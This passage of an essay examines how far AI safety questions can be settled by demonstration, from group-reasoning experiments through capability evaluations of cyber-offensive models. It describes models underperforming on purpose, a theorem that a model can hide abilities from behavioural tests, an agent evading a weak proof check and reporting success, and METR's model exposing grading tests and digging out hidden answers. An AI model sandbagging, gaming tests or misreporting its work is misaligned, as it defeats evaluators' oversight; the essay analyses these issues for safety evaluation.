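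The perfect score leaves out one group, and including it would make the score 11 out of 12. That group had a correct member but rejected her answer, arguing that "married" and "not married" may not cover everybody because it is unclear where widowers and people in civil unions belong. The researchers excluded the group because its members understood the logic but had a defensible reason to answer differently. A demonstration can therefore fail among people who reason well if they do not meet the first of Laughlin and Ellis's conditions, which is that they accept the system within which the answer is correct. People who disagree about what counts as an attack on a "hardened" system could have the same trouble with an AI model's test results.

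In the other eleven groups, nobody was right at the start. Three of these groups worked out the answer together. The other eight agreed on a wrong answer, so 8 of the 22 agreements in this experiment were mistaken. Most people who were wrong believed that the question had no determinable answer, so a group can also be wrong about whether a question is demonstrable.

The researchers then gave three arithmetic problems to 151 French schoolchildren aged about ten. On two of the problems, 14 of the 15 groups with a correct member adopted the right answer. On the third, about a stamp collector's trades, only 8 of 13 did, and confidence predicted the outcome about as well as correctness did. The children who solved it had added and subtracted the amounts in order, so they understood the problem. In 1967, Homer Johnson and John Torcivia had found a similar pattern when pairs of adults worked on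 a puzzle about trading horses. Trouche and colleagues suggest that some members find it hard to contradict a confident person who has the tempting wrong answer. The stamp result is a weakness in their argument, since that problem is as demonstrable as any sum.

They also describe problems where we should not expect arguments to help. Participants who don't know Bayes' theorem (the rule for updating a probability on new evidence) are unlikely to discover it in a half-hour discussion, and sensible arguments may then lead them to the wrong answer. Even specialists have long disagreed about the correct answer to some of these problems. A young field may have many questions that nobody yet has the concepts to settle by demonstration.

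### Hidden profiles

So far, one member could have solved each problem alone. Now suppose three people have tested an AI model. All three know of the same three signs that it is safe, and each has also seen two signs of danger that the other two have not. Each tester therefore knows of more signs of safety than of danger, but together they know of three signs of safety and six of danger. If the signs are equally important, all three testers will wrongly favour calling the model safe until they share what they have seen.

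In a *hidden profile*, the information that everyone shares favours one option, while the full information favours another, so nobody can identify the better option before the discussion. *Effects of Consensus Information and Task Demonstrability on Preference-Consistent Information Evaluation* (Rothmund, Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt, 2011) describes several reasons why groups often fail to find it. Members don't mention what only they know. When they do, the group may still bargain over the preferences its members arrived with. Even when members have read all the information, they tend to give more credit to whatever supports the option they already prefer.

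In 1992, Garold Stasser and Dennis Stewart compared groups that thought their problem had a correct answer with groups that thought they were making a judgement. According to Rothmund and colleagues, the groups that expected a correct answer made better decisions and discussed more of the critical information, which only some members had and which counted against their preferences. This suggests that calling a question a matter of judgement may lead people to stop looking for the fact that would settle it.

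Rothmund and colleagues tested whether this belief also changes how people weigh the evidence they have. They gave 120 students, in sessions of four, a sheet describing two candidates for a job at a travel agency. Each student chose a candidate, then received three more sheets, supposedly those the other students had read. Most of the information on these sheets repeated the first, but three-quarters of the new items favoured the candidate the student had not chosen. Based on all four sheets, that candidate was clearly better.

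Before handing out the extra sheets, the experimenter told some students that two of the other three agreed with them. Others heard that all three disagreed, and a control group heard nothing about the others' preferences. These reports were made up. The researchers also told half the students that one candidate was demonstrably better and the other half that nobody could demonstrate this.

Only 22% of the students who believed they were in the majority ended up choosing the better candidate, compared with 56% of those who believed they were in the minority and 53% of those who had heard nothing. Students who believed they were in the majority also rated new information more favourably when it supported their choice, which explained part of the difference. Those who believed they were in the minority did not clearly do better than those who had heard nothing, and some of them may simply have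 switched to the side with more people.

The description of the task did not significantly affect the decisions. Students who had heard that there was a demonstrable answer chose correctly 41% of the time, and the others 47%. The description did make students less biased when they knew nothing about their colleagues' preferences, but not when they knew whether they were in the majority. These results don't contradict Stasser and Stewart's. In the 2011 experiment, every student received all the information, so the description could not help by getting people to share more of it. The students also never discussed the task, and the description had only a weak effect on how demonstrable they thought the answer was. Those who had heard that it was demonstrable gave it 3.3 on a scale from 0 to 6, and the others 2.7.

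Rothmund and colleagues write that 90% of group discussions begin with members stating their preferences. A committee deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold could easily avoid this by having everyone read all the test reports before anyone gives an opinion.

### When discussion spreads a mistake

Many factual questions have a right answer that no member of a group can prove. Burdea and Woon (2025) studied such questions in *Getting it right*, using 250 students in Pittsburgh. The students voted in groups of five on whether statements were true or false, and each member earned a dollar if the majority was right. Half of the 32 statements were claims by politicians, and most of the rest were facts relevant to policy. In some sessions, members could exchange messages for up to three minutes before voting.

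The researchers sorted the statements by how often students were right about them beforehand. The table gives the percentages of votes and of group decisions that were correct.

| Statements | Individual votes, no chat | Group decisions, no chat | Individual votes, with chat | Group decisions, with chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 77 | 92 | 81 | 83 |
| Medium | 52 | 52 | 57 | 56 |
| Hard | 33 | 22 | 44 | 44 |

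Chatting doubled the groups' accuracy on hard statements but reduced it on easy ones, even though individual votes on the easy ones became slightly more accurate. Condorcet's theorem helps to explain how groups can get worse while their members get better. If five people vote independently and each has a 0.77 probability of being right, the majority is right 92% of the time, as it was in the groups that could not chat. With a probability of 0.81, as in the groups that chatted, the majority should be right 95% of the time. Those groups were right only 83% of the time because their members no longer voted independently. Between 65% and 70% of their votes were unanimous, compared with 15% to 20% without a chat.

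On hard statements most people are wrong, so voting independently is a disadvantage. But the chat also improved people's opinions. If members who were right 44% of the time had voted independently, the majority would have been right about 39% of the time, far above the 22% for groups that could not chat. Burdea and Woon suggest another explanation, that chatting spreads doubt and leads groups to guess, but they note that this does not fit the statements of medium difficulty. They treat the comparison by difficulty as exploratory because they could not know in advance which statements the students would find hard.

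Groups' accuracy varied a great deal from statement to statement. Every group that chatted rejected the false claim that Rome hosted the first Summer Olympics in 1896; the Games were in Athens. A senator's claim that 90% of Americans wanted stronger background checks for gun buyers was rated true by the fact-checking site PolitiFact, but every group that chatted got it wrong. The number of unauthorised immigrants had fallen since 2007, but in one discussion four members each said they thought it had risen, and nobody gave a reason.

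Discussions of harder statements tended to be longer and include more reasoning. A panel could record every member's opinion before and after a discussion to show outsiders how much the discussion changed members' minds.

### Outside the laboratory

In all of these experiments, the researchers could score the groups because they knew the right answer. They could also tell a group in advance whether it had enough information to find that answer. Nobody can do either for a committee deciding whether a model's successors will double the pace of research. The experiments therefore provide good evidence about how groups recognise a demonstration, but much weaker evidence about how they behave when a demonstration may not exist.

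The participants also had little to lose. Burdea and Woon paid them about $16 each for a 90-minute session and reshuffled the groups before every round, so they had little reason to fear offending anyone. A safety evaluator may have to tell a boss, or a colleague of several years, that the company should not sell a product that is about to earn it a lot of money.

People with conflicting interests can still learn the truth. In *Collective Induction Without Cooperation?*, Maciejovsky and Budescu (2007) replaced friendly discussion of the Wason task with competitive auctions, and participants learned roughly as much. However, an auction can reward people for being right only if its organiser knows the answer.

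Researchers studying real organisations have first had to work out how to measure demonstrability there. Bonner, Shannahan and colleagues (2022), in *The Theory and Measurement of Expertise-Based Problem Solving in Organizational Teams*, argue that the original concept is poorly suited to teams that stay together, have members with different expertise, and work on complex tasks with many parts. They restate its four conditions to fit such teams and offer a questionnaire for measuring them.

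*Task demonstrability a key component for how groups solve problems most effectively* (Niccum, 2022) describes how researchers developed a questionnaire about the four conditions. They wrote 42 statements, such as one about whether the group had a shared understanding of its aim. About 200 people rated how well each statement matched the conditions, and the researchers kept the best 12. About 200 other people then used these to rate a team project they had worked on. A company could use the questionnaire to find out whether, for example, its evaluators feel they lack information or that nobody listens to them. But the ratings only record how members see their team, so a team that shares a mistake might rate its own understanding very highly.

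Nathan Meikle, one of the researchers, gives an example of a demonstration among real experts. After the space shuttle Challenger broke apart in 1986, a 14-member commission investigated the cause. At one of its meetings, the physicist Richard Feynman clamped a piece of the rubber used to seal the booster rockets' joints and put it in a glass of ice water. The rubber stayed compressed for a while after he released it, so everyone could see that cold rubber would not spring back quickly enough to seal a joint.

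This is a single anecdote, and the commission had other evidence linking the seals to the accident. Unlike people deciding whether to launch, Feynman already knew that something had gone wrong. He needed only one example of the seal material failing in the cold. If the rubber had sprung back instantly, that would not have shown that the shuttle was safe to fly, because other parts might still have failed.

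## Which AI safety questions could be demonstrated

Whether a group can settle a question by demonstration depends a great deal on the question's logical form. One successful attack is enough to show that an AI model can break into a server, but to show that it can't, an evaluator would have to rule out every attack that anyone might make with it, including attacks that use tools nobody has written yet. The table lists the main forms, with an example of each and which of Laughlin's conditions fails, if any.

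| Form | Example | What prevents a demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| A capability is present | Can the model break into this server? | Nothing, once someone has an attack that others can rerun |
| A capability is absent | Is there no way to make the model break in? | Too little information, because nobody has tried every method |
| A behaviour is rarer than some rate | Does the model help with fewer than 1 in 10,000 disguised requests for a weapon? | Nothing, if the rate isn't tiny and the test requests resemble real ones |
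| Access causes uplift | Do novices complete more of a laboratory procedure with the model than without it? | Nothing for the procedure, in a large trial; too little information about real weapons |
| A model has hidden aims | Does the model do badly on purpose when it recognises a test? | Too little information, unless someone catches it, because an honest model could give the same answers |
| A future harm will occur | Will somebody use the model to cause a blackout next year? | Too little information until the year is over |
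| Safeguards suffice | Will the filters stop enough attackers? | Too little information about future attacks, and no shared standard for "enough" |
| The model should be released | Should the company sell it next month? | No shared system for weighing benefits against risks |

*Uplift* is how much more people achieve with an AI system than without it. Laughlin's other conditions can fail for any of these questions. For example, a colleague may not be able to follow the log of an attack, or the employee who has the log may not want to show it to their boss.

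### Presence and absence

A single success proves that a model has a capability. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) call such a success conclusive in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*. Failures can't prove that the model lacks the capability, however many there are, because an untried way of using the model might work.

A demonstration proves only what happened in the test. Nobody can ethically check whether an amateur could build a biological weapon with a model's help. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) gives the example of testers instead giving the model a multiple-choice exam on making a pathogen. People can agree on the exam score and still disagree about whether the model would enable an amateur to build the weapon. A model may also be able to do something but rarely attempt it, and *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*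 (2026) treats ability and the tendency to use it as separate things to test.

Failures are much weaker evidence. Suppose a model succeeds at a task in 10% of runs. Testers who stop after ten runs will miss the capability 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰), while an attacker who has the model can keep trying until it succeeds. Testers need 29 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success.

Repeating a test doesn't help when the testers are using the model badly. Barnett and Thiergart describe a test in which OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of a set of software flaws called buffer overflows. Other researchers then gave the same model better scaffolding, and it exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% when it could try several times. Repeating the original test a thousand times would only have given a more precise estimate of the 5%. *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that a claim about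 a model's capability is really a claim about a testing configuration unless the testers report how they elicited the capability.

According to Barnett and Thiergart, testers have no principled way to tell whether they have elicited a model's full capabilities. A model that narrowly fails at each part of a dangerous task might learn the missing parts from material in its prompt. Testers also look only for dangers they have thought of.

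A company worried about misuse can make its job easier by claiming only that attackers with certain resources couldn't elicit the capability, rather than that nobody ever could. Its testers can have advantages over those attackers, such as a version of the model that doesn't refuse, or permission to train the model further. Barnett and Thiergart accept that this could work in principle. But they doubt that testers could outdo a hostile state, and anyone who steals the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) gets most of the same advantages. The approach also doesn't help if the worry is that the model will act on its own, because it might use abilities that no human found.

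Another reply is to leave a margin for error. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) recommends treating test results as lower bounds and keeping conservative safety margins. A company might require stronger safeguards when a model can do some of the steps of an attack, before it can do them all. This is sensible, but someone has to decide how wide the margin should be. Barnett and Thiergart point out that a dangerous ability could arrive at the same time as the easier abilities meant to warn of it, in which case no margin based on those easier abilities would be wide enough. Testers can demonstrate that a model scored below the threshold, but they have to judge whether the threshold is in the right place.

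### Models that underperform on purpose

A model might also fail a test deliberately, which researchers call *sandbagging*. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) describes an exercise in which evaluators could not reliably distinguish models that other researchers had trained to underperform from models that were performing as well as they could.

There is a theoretical reason to expect this to be hard. Suppose an examiner can tell red wine from white but can't tell one red from another. She gives blindfolded candidates two glasses at a time and asks whether the wines are the same. A candidate who can't tell red from white must give the same answer for a red and a white as for two reds, so he will get one of them wrong. But a candidate who can tell reds apart can pretend that they all taste alike, and the examiner can't detect the pretence.

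Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, proves a general version of this. If a model confuses two things that an evaluator can tell apart, the evaluator can discover this by testing the model on both. But a model that draws all the evaluator's distinctions and others can behave as if it drew no more than the evaluator does, provided it knows how the evaluator perceives the test. A pass therefore establishes a minimum for what the model can distinguish, but not a maximum. No amount of behavioural testing can reveal that a model is exactly imitating a weaker one. Mahran concludes that any argument from behaviour alone that a model lacks an ability must assume the model is cooperating.

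The theorem assumes a perfect imitator, a model that can carry out any disguise its perceptions allow. A real model may slip, which makes the result less bleak in practice. Training a model on correct answers can also bring out abilities it had concealed. But Barnett and Thiergart note that this requires having correct answers, and nobody has any for a type of attack that no human has discovered.

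Questions about hidden aims have the same asymmetry. Researchers sometimes use a *honeypot*, a situation in which a model could apparently do harm without anyone noticing. Harmful behaviour in a honeypot demonstrates something alarming, but a model that behaves well may be harmless or may have recognised the trap. Examining a model's internal workings can provide evidence that its behaviour can't, but Mahran shows that a probe can't prove a distinction absent if it can't tell apart the internal states that would reveal that distinction.

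### The rule of three

Testers can do better with a question about how often something happens. Suppose a model gives dangerous help at an unknown rate *p*, and testers send it *n* independent requests. The chance that it refuses them all is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With 95% confidence, the testers can rule out any rate that would give them such a clean record less than 5% of the time. At the borderline rate,

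(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. After 300 clean trials, the bound is 3/300, or 1%. The 95% means that if the true rate is 1% or more, the model has at most a 5% chance of getting through 300 trials without a failure (0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.049). It does not mean that the rate has a 95% chance of being below 1%, because that chance also depends on what the testers had reason to believe before the test.

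Ruling out a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 takes 30,000 trials without a failure, and ruling out 1 in a million takes three million. An AI model can answer 30,000 requests quickly, so these numbers are practical for short exchanges, at least if a computer can grade the answers. They are much less practical if each trial is a week-long hacking attempt, or if a biologist has to read every answer. Even a rate that sounds low may be too high. A service that handles a hundred million requests a day and fails on one in a million will fail 100 times a day.

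The trials must also be independent. If the testers write ten requests and word each one thirty ways, they have 300 trials, but a model that refuses one wording of a request may well refuse them all. In the worst case, the 300 trials are only as informative as ten, and ten clean trials put an upper bound of 26% on the rate.

### Why testing cannot certify very rare disasters

Engineers faced this problem long before chatbots. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, discuss a common requirement that critical systems on civil aircraft have fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. This is less extreme than it looks, since at that rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10% chance of one such failure over 30 years.

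Suppose a system fails at some constant rate, and an observer starts with no idea what the rate is. If the system has run for *t*₀ hours without failing, Littlewood and Strigini calculate that the probability it will run for another *t* hours without failing is

*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*).

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the system has a 50% chance of running another 1,000 hours without one, and about a 0.1% chance of running another million. An observer would have to watch it run without a failure for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years, before giving it a 50% chance of running another billion.

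Fixing faults as they appear doesn't get around this. In one command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini examined, the total testing time was 22 times the estimated average time to the next failure at the 40th failure, and 70 times at the 130th. Testing tends to find the common faults early and leave the ones that rarely show. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in every 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and then the failure-free hours before the repair are little evidence of reliability. An AI company that patches its filters whenever someone finds a jailbreak has this problem constantly.

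A good record with earlier products helps only a little. If a method has worked *n* times out of *n*, and the observer again knew nothing beforehand, the probability that it will work next time is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). A company that has released ten models without a disaster could claim a probability of 11/12, or 92%, that the next release will also avoid one. This assumes the next model is much like the last ten, but companies usually advertise new models as different from earlier ones.

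Littlewood and Strigini conclude that anyone who is very confident in such a system after a feasible test must have been very confident before it. That confidence might be justified, but it must be based on something other than the test. Because of this difficulty, aviation authorities set no numerical requirement for software errors. They issued guidelines on good practice instead, and so decided on other grounds whether the software was good enough. British nuclear guidelines instead prohibited engineers from ever assuming that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands, so the rest of the plant had to be safe enough without better software. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that a later international safety standard, IEC 61508, still described ultra-high reliability as very difficult to demonstrate by statistical testing.

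Unlike aircraft makers, AI developers can run a million copies of a model at once, if they can afford it, and accumulate a billion hours in six weeks. For them, the number of hours may matter less than whether they are the right kind.

### When tests differ from use

All these calculations assume that the test conditions resemble the conditions of use. Littlewood and Strigini write that nobody knew how to predict a program's reliability in one environment from tests in another, because nobody could say how much more demanding one environment was than the other. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that covers a million miles without needing help from its test driver. If other motorists later learn that such cars always yield, they may drive more aggressively around them, and the million miles will no longer be a good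 guide to how the car will perform.

Some people deliberately try to make AI models fail. Suppose one wording in a billion gets past a model's filters. Three million random requests would have only a 0.3% chance of including it. But once one attacker finds it and posts it online, every other attacker can use it, and the relevant failure rate rises from one in a billion to nearly 100%. Dalrymple and colleagues recall that ChatGPT's makers and testers evaluated it for months before its release, but users got around its precautions within a day.

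A company that asks whether its safeguards are sufficient can measure how often attackers get through them now, but it has to guess what attackers will try in the future. It could instead ask a question it can answer, such as whether a hired team can get through within 200 hours. The result is useful as long as the company doesn't treat it as an answer to the original question.

### Trials of uplift

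Uplift is the effect a model has on what people can do, so measuring it requires a comparison. Testers usually assign volunteers at random to work with or without the model, then compare how far they get. An outsider with the data can check the calculation. A large trial can also put both upper and lower bounds on uplift, whereas a search for hidden abilities can only provide a lower bound on what a model can do.

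Small trials leave experts a lot of room to disagree about how much a model helps. If 10 of 50 volunteers succeed with the model's help and 5 of another 50 succeed without it, the model seems to have raised the success rate by 10 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about −4 to +24 points. One expert could conclude from this result that the model is useless and another that it is a serious danger, without either making an arithmetic error. With 500 volunteers in each group and the same success rates, the interval would narrow to between about 6 and 14 points.

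Even then, the trial only measures how much the model helped those volunteers with that task in the time they had, and a determined group might practise with the model for a year. Since the task can't be making an actual weapon, experts still have to judge how much further someone who can do the task would have to go to make one.

### What a machine-checked proof settles

A mathematical proof can cover infinitely many cases. Nobody needs to test whether two odd numbers always add to an even one, because (2*a* + 1) + (2*b* + 1) = 2(*a* + *b* + 1) for all integers *a* and *b*. *Formal verification* applies the same idea to software. A programmer states exactly what a program must do and proves that it does so for every permitted input. In the programming language Lean, a small program called the kernel checks each step of the proof, so a reader who trusts the kernel doesn't need to follow the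 argument.

In 2026, AI made such proofs much easier to produce. Ten AI agents built a version of zlib, a widely used file-compression program, and proved in Lean that decompressing a compressed file always gives back the original if the file is smaller than a gigabyte. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how another AI agent tried to break the program with 105 million automatically generated inputs. If those inputs had been independent random trials, finding no failures would have bounded the failure rate at about 1 in 35 million, whereas the proof covers every file under a gigabyte.

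The attack found no memory faults in the verified code, but it found two bugs elsewhere. One let a crafted file crash the part of the program that reads archives. The agents had proved nothing about that part. The other was in Lean's runtime, the supporting software that every Lean program relies on.

The specification of what a program should do can also be wrong, and a valid proof that the program meets it doesn't show that the program does what was intended. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) describes security software that AI agents wrote and proved correct. One encoder passed although it worked for only one of the settings it was supposed to support. In another case, an agent got around a weak check and reported success. Symbolic Software's *Cryspen Series* (2026), written by one side in a public dispute, claims to have found two errors in the mathematical specification of a verified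 cryptographic library.

The checker can be wrong too. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an unsolved problem about whole numbers, produced with help from AI. Lean accepted it because of a bug in its kernel. According to *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, a week-old version of an independent checker also accepted it, because of an unrelated bug. Lean's developers announced the repair in Lean FRO's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) and promised to invest in more independent checkers. In September, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) described a different trick, using a mismatch between Lean's logic and its compiled code to "prove" Fermat's theorem in a few lines. Listing the proof's assumptions in Lean would have shown that the proof relied on trusting the compiler.

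Despite these failures, machine-checked proof is not a matter of opinion. Kiran Gopinathan reduced the Collatz trick to a short proof of an obviously false statement, which showed that the bug was real without anyone having to vote on it. The developers had a fix an hour after receiving the proof.

In 1993, Littlewood and Strigini wrote that proofs might one day give "practically complete" assurance for small, well-understood problems, but had not yet done so for any. That has arguably changed. Lean FRO records a July 2026 report from Microsoft Research on verifying cryptographic code that is in use. *Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software* (2026) describes AI agents that speed up existing programs and prove that the new version is equivalent to the old one. This avoids the need for a new specification, but the new program inherits the old one's mistakes. Larger projects remain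 difficult. *Vero* (2026) tested whether AI systems could write whole collections of code and prove them correct. The best system fully solved 27 of 43, and ten were not solved by any system.

All of these programs have tasks that someone can specify exactly. It is much harder to specify "does not help anyone build a weapon".

### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues propose extending proof to AI systems that act in the world. Their approach, *guaranteed safe AI*, has three parts. A *world model* describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, including what is uncertain. A *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* then produces a proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or a reliable upper limit on the probability that it won't.

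They defend the approach by comparing AI to bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade. Once engineers had a better theory of structures, the failure rate fell below 0.4% per decade. A theory can justify confidence in a bridge before anyone has driven across it. Littlewood and Strigini found that software lacked this kind of justification.

In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds objects that this doesn't remove the problem, because someone still has to show that the world model matches the world. Littlewood and Strigini had earlier made the same point about software, where a proof applies to a formal description of the product and its environment rather than to the product itself.

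Nora Ammann, who helped to write the original proposal, replies in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that the world model has to be accurate but doesn't have to be exact. It can predict that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees without predicting the exact temperature. Similarly, the designers of a robot arm that works near people can't predict where a person will walk, but they can assume that nobody moves faster than, say, three metres per second. If the arm needs a fifth of a second to stop, a person can come at most 60 centimetres closer while it brakes. So the designers can prove that the arm will stop in time if it starts braking when the person is at least 60 centimetres away, plus the distance the arm travels while stopping.

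This seems a good answer for robot arms. It's less convincing for a chatbot that might manipulate people, and a commenter on Ammann's essay asks how anyone would make such a model of human psychology. If the model puts no limit on what a persuasive message can make people do, no message will pass. If it does set a limit, someone has to defend it, and psychologists have no figure comparable to a top walking speed. Hatfield-Dodds, commenting on the same essay, calls the programme "vaporware" and asks for a working demonstration. Another commenter thinks this is unfair to a proposal less than a year old.

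Some critics go further and argue that nobody could ever prove a superintelligent system safe, because it could run any program, and no procedure can determine for every possible program whether it is harmful. CSER's *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* points out that many particular programs are easy to predict, such as one that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops. Engineers can choose to build only systems they can verify, though this may exclude the systems that companies most want to sell. Steve Omohundro, another of the proposal's supporters, agrees that directly proving properties of the neural networks in today's leading models is unlikely to be practical.

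He therefore suggests leaving the network unverified and putting a *gatekeeper*, a much simpler program, between it and the world. The AI would have to supply a proof with each action it proposed, and the gatekeeper would check the proof before allowing the action. For example, a gatekeeper could control a machine that makes DNA, and allow only sequences on an approved list. Engineers could try to prove that the machine never makes anything else. Omohundro doesn't expect them to prove which sequences are harmless to humans, and would leave the list to a biosafety board.

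## Direct tests of AI systems

A model like Astra is far too complicated for the kind of proof that AI agents wrote for zlib, so OpenAI had to test it on tasks. To reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, Astra had to either build exploits for unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or carry out a novel attack on a well-defended target when given only a broad goal.

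### From "cannot rule out" to "meets"

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra met the threshold. It had reached this conclusion the night before, after internal evaluations over the previous few days showed large improvements in coding and hacking. OpenAI published no scores but promised to have government agencies and AI safety organisations test the model. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which OpenAI had published by 18 August, described "preliminary evidence" that Astra might meet the threshold.

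ExploitBench tests whether a model can write exploits for 41 known flaws in V8, the program that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. For each flaw, the model gets a short description and the code that fixed it. Astra scored 100%, but this result is less informative than it looks because OpenAI suspected *contamination*, meaning that the model had seen some of the answers in training. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes one task in which Astra failed to exploit the intended flaw, then recalled a different flaw from 2024 and used it to take control of the program.

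A criminal can use a remembered flaw against someone who hasn't updated their software, but the threshold doesn't describe that ability. OpenAI therefore built a new version of the benchmark from 20 serious V8 flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra took control far more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used far less text. It also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported, which are better evidence than the score because Astra can't have read about them.

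OpenAI's security experts also gave Astra two hardened targets, a widely used browser and the core of an operating system. The experts could watch for danger and check the results, but not suggest ideas or steer the research. Astra had the source code, standard tools, web access and up to 64 subagents, AI helpers that work on parts of the job.

After 29 hours, Astra had a working exploit for the browser. The experts then discovered that the version it had attacked lacked some of the official release's protections. They asked Astra to adapt the exploit to the official release, and it succeeded after another 12 hours. Astra took no more than 12 hours to build an operating system exploit that gives an ordinary user full control of the machine.

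The experts had Astra attack the official release, which spared them a potentially long argument about how much the missing protections mattered.

On 1 September, OpenAI announced that it now believed Astra met the threshold. It didn't say which of the two conditions Astra met, though its description of the finding closely follows the first. That condition requires exploits for "many" critical systems, and the expert tests covered two targets. Rerunning the exploits can't establish whether two targets, plus the flaws Astra found during the benchmarks, are enough to represent many. OpenAI still had to use some judgement, but much less than it would have needed with exam scores.

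### What outsiders could check

Outsiders could check very little of this when OpenAI announced it. The company withheld the products' names and configurations and how the exploits worked, with good reason, because the flaws might still be unpatched. For example, OpenAI wrote on 1 September that Astra had combined several flaws to take over the operating system, but wrote in the system card two days later that it had used only one. Readers can't tell which version is right, though the difference hardly affects the finding.

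The software's maintainers are better able to check the flaws, because OpenAI sent them reports and they can test their own products.

The security company Irregular tested Astra and published the results in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. Its main test, FrontierCyber, uses real software and hardware with no planted flaws. Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Astra broke into a widely used database system and found a way to alter text messages on an up-to-date phone. It also took over part of a common browser, but only when the sandbox that confines such attacks was switched off.

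Neither model solved any of the seven hardest challenges, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. These results are in tension with OpenAI's account of successful attacks on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. They don't refute it, since Astra could fail on some targets and succeed on others, and it may have had more time or more helpers in OpenAI's tests. But they give some reason to doubt that Astra can break into "many" hardened systems. If it could break into most of them, Irregular should probably have seen it happen at least once.

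Irregular didn't dispute the determination, but it concluded only that attackers using Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real-world systems, which is a weaker claim than OpenAI's. Informed people could accept every exploit in both sets of tests and still disagree about whether Astra met the first condition as written.

### A simulated attack on a company

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government body, avoids the problem of secret targets by building its own targets. One of them, The Last Ones, is a simulated company network. Taking it over requires 32 steps, starting with a search for weak points, and AISI estimates that this would take humans 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to take over the whole network. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on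 average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

Ten attempts are too few to show how often a model will succeed. If it succeeds in three of them, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 65%.

Mythos Preview failed to complete a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which includes the kind of equipment that runs industrial machinery. AISI warned against reading much into this, because the model got stuck in the ordinary office computers and had little chance to attack the machinery. By May, AISI had tested a newer version of the same model. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this version completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts. It also completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10, up from 3 for the earlier version, but that difference could easily be luck.

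It was still unclear how closely the simulations resemble a real company. They have no security staff trying to stop the attack, and the model isn't penalised for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them, but couldn't say for sure how the model would do against good defences. AISI is now building simulations with active defenders. Until it has tested models on those, experts who watched the attack succeed could still disagree about whether the model threatens banks.

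### Three answers from one set of tests

Sometimes even the score depends on a choice that the data don't determine. METR gives AI models software tasks and compares their success with how long skilled humans need for the same work. A model's *50% time horizon* is how long skilled humans need for tasks that the model is expected to complete half the time.

When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected more cheating than it had with any public model on the same setup. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test or breaks the task's rules. For example, Sol hid code in its draft answers that revealed the tests METR would use to grade it. In another task, it dug out hidden source code containing the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

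| Treatment of the cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

Counting cheating attempts as failures, METR's standard method, measures how well Sol does when only honest work counts. But this may underestimate Sol's ability, because a model that cheated on a task might also have been able to do it honestly. Leaving the attempts out assumes that Sol would have done about as well on those tasks as on similar ones where it didn't cheat. It also left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks. Counting the attempts as successes measures how well Sol can get a passing grade by any means, which might interest someone worried about hacking but reveals little about its engineering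 skill.

The test also has few long tasks. The Decoder reports that only 5 of METR's 228 tasks are designed to take 16 hours or more, so an estimate of 270 hours is mostly extrapolation. METR considers none of the three numbers robust.

METR still concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research and did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement. It based this on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had shared, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. The conclusion may well be right, but it is a judgement based on several kinds of indirect evidence. OpenAI also had the legal right to stop METR from publishing conclusions about risk that depended on private information. METR writes that OpenAI's review did not change its conclusions, but that the public still shouldn't treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

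AISI makes a choice of this kind when it measures time horizons for hacking. It limits each model to 2.5 million tokens (pieces of text) per task, although it allows up to 100 million in its tests on simulated networks. Without the limit, the best models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a time horizon. The limit makes models easier to compare over time, but AISI acknowledges that this understates what they can do.

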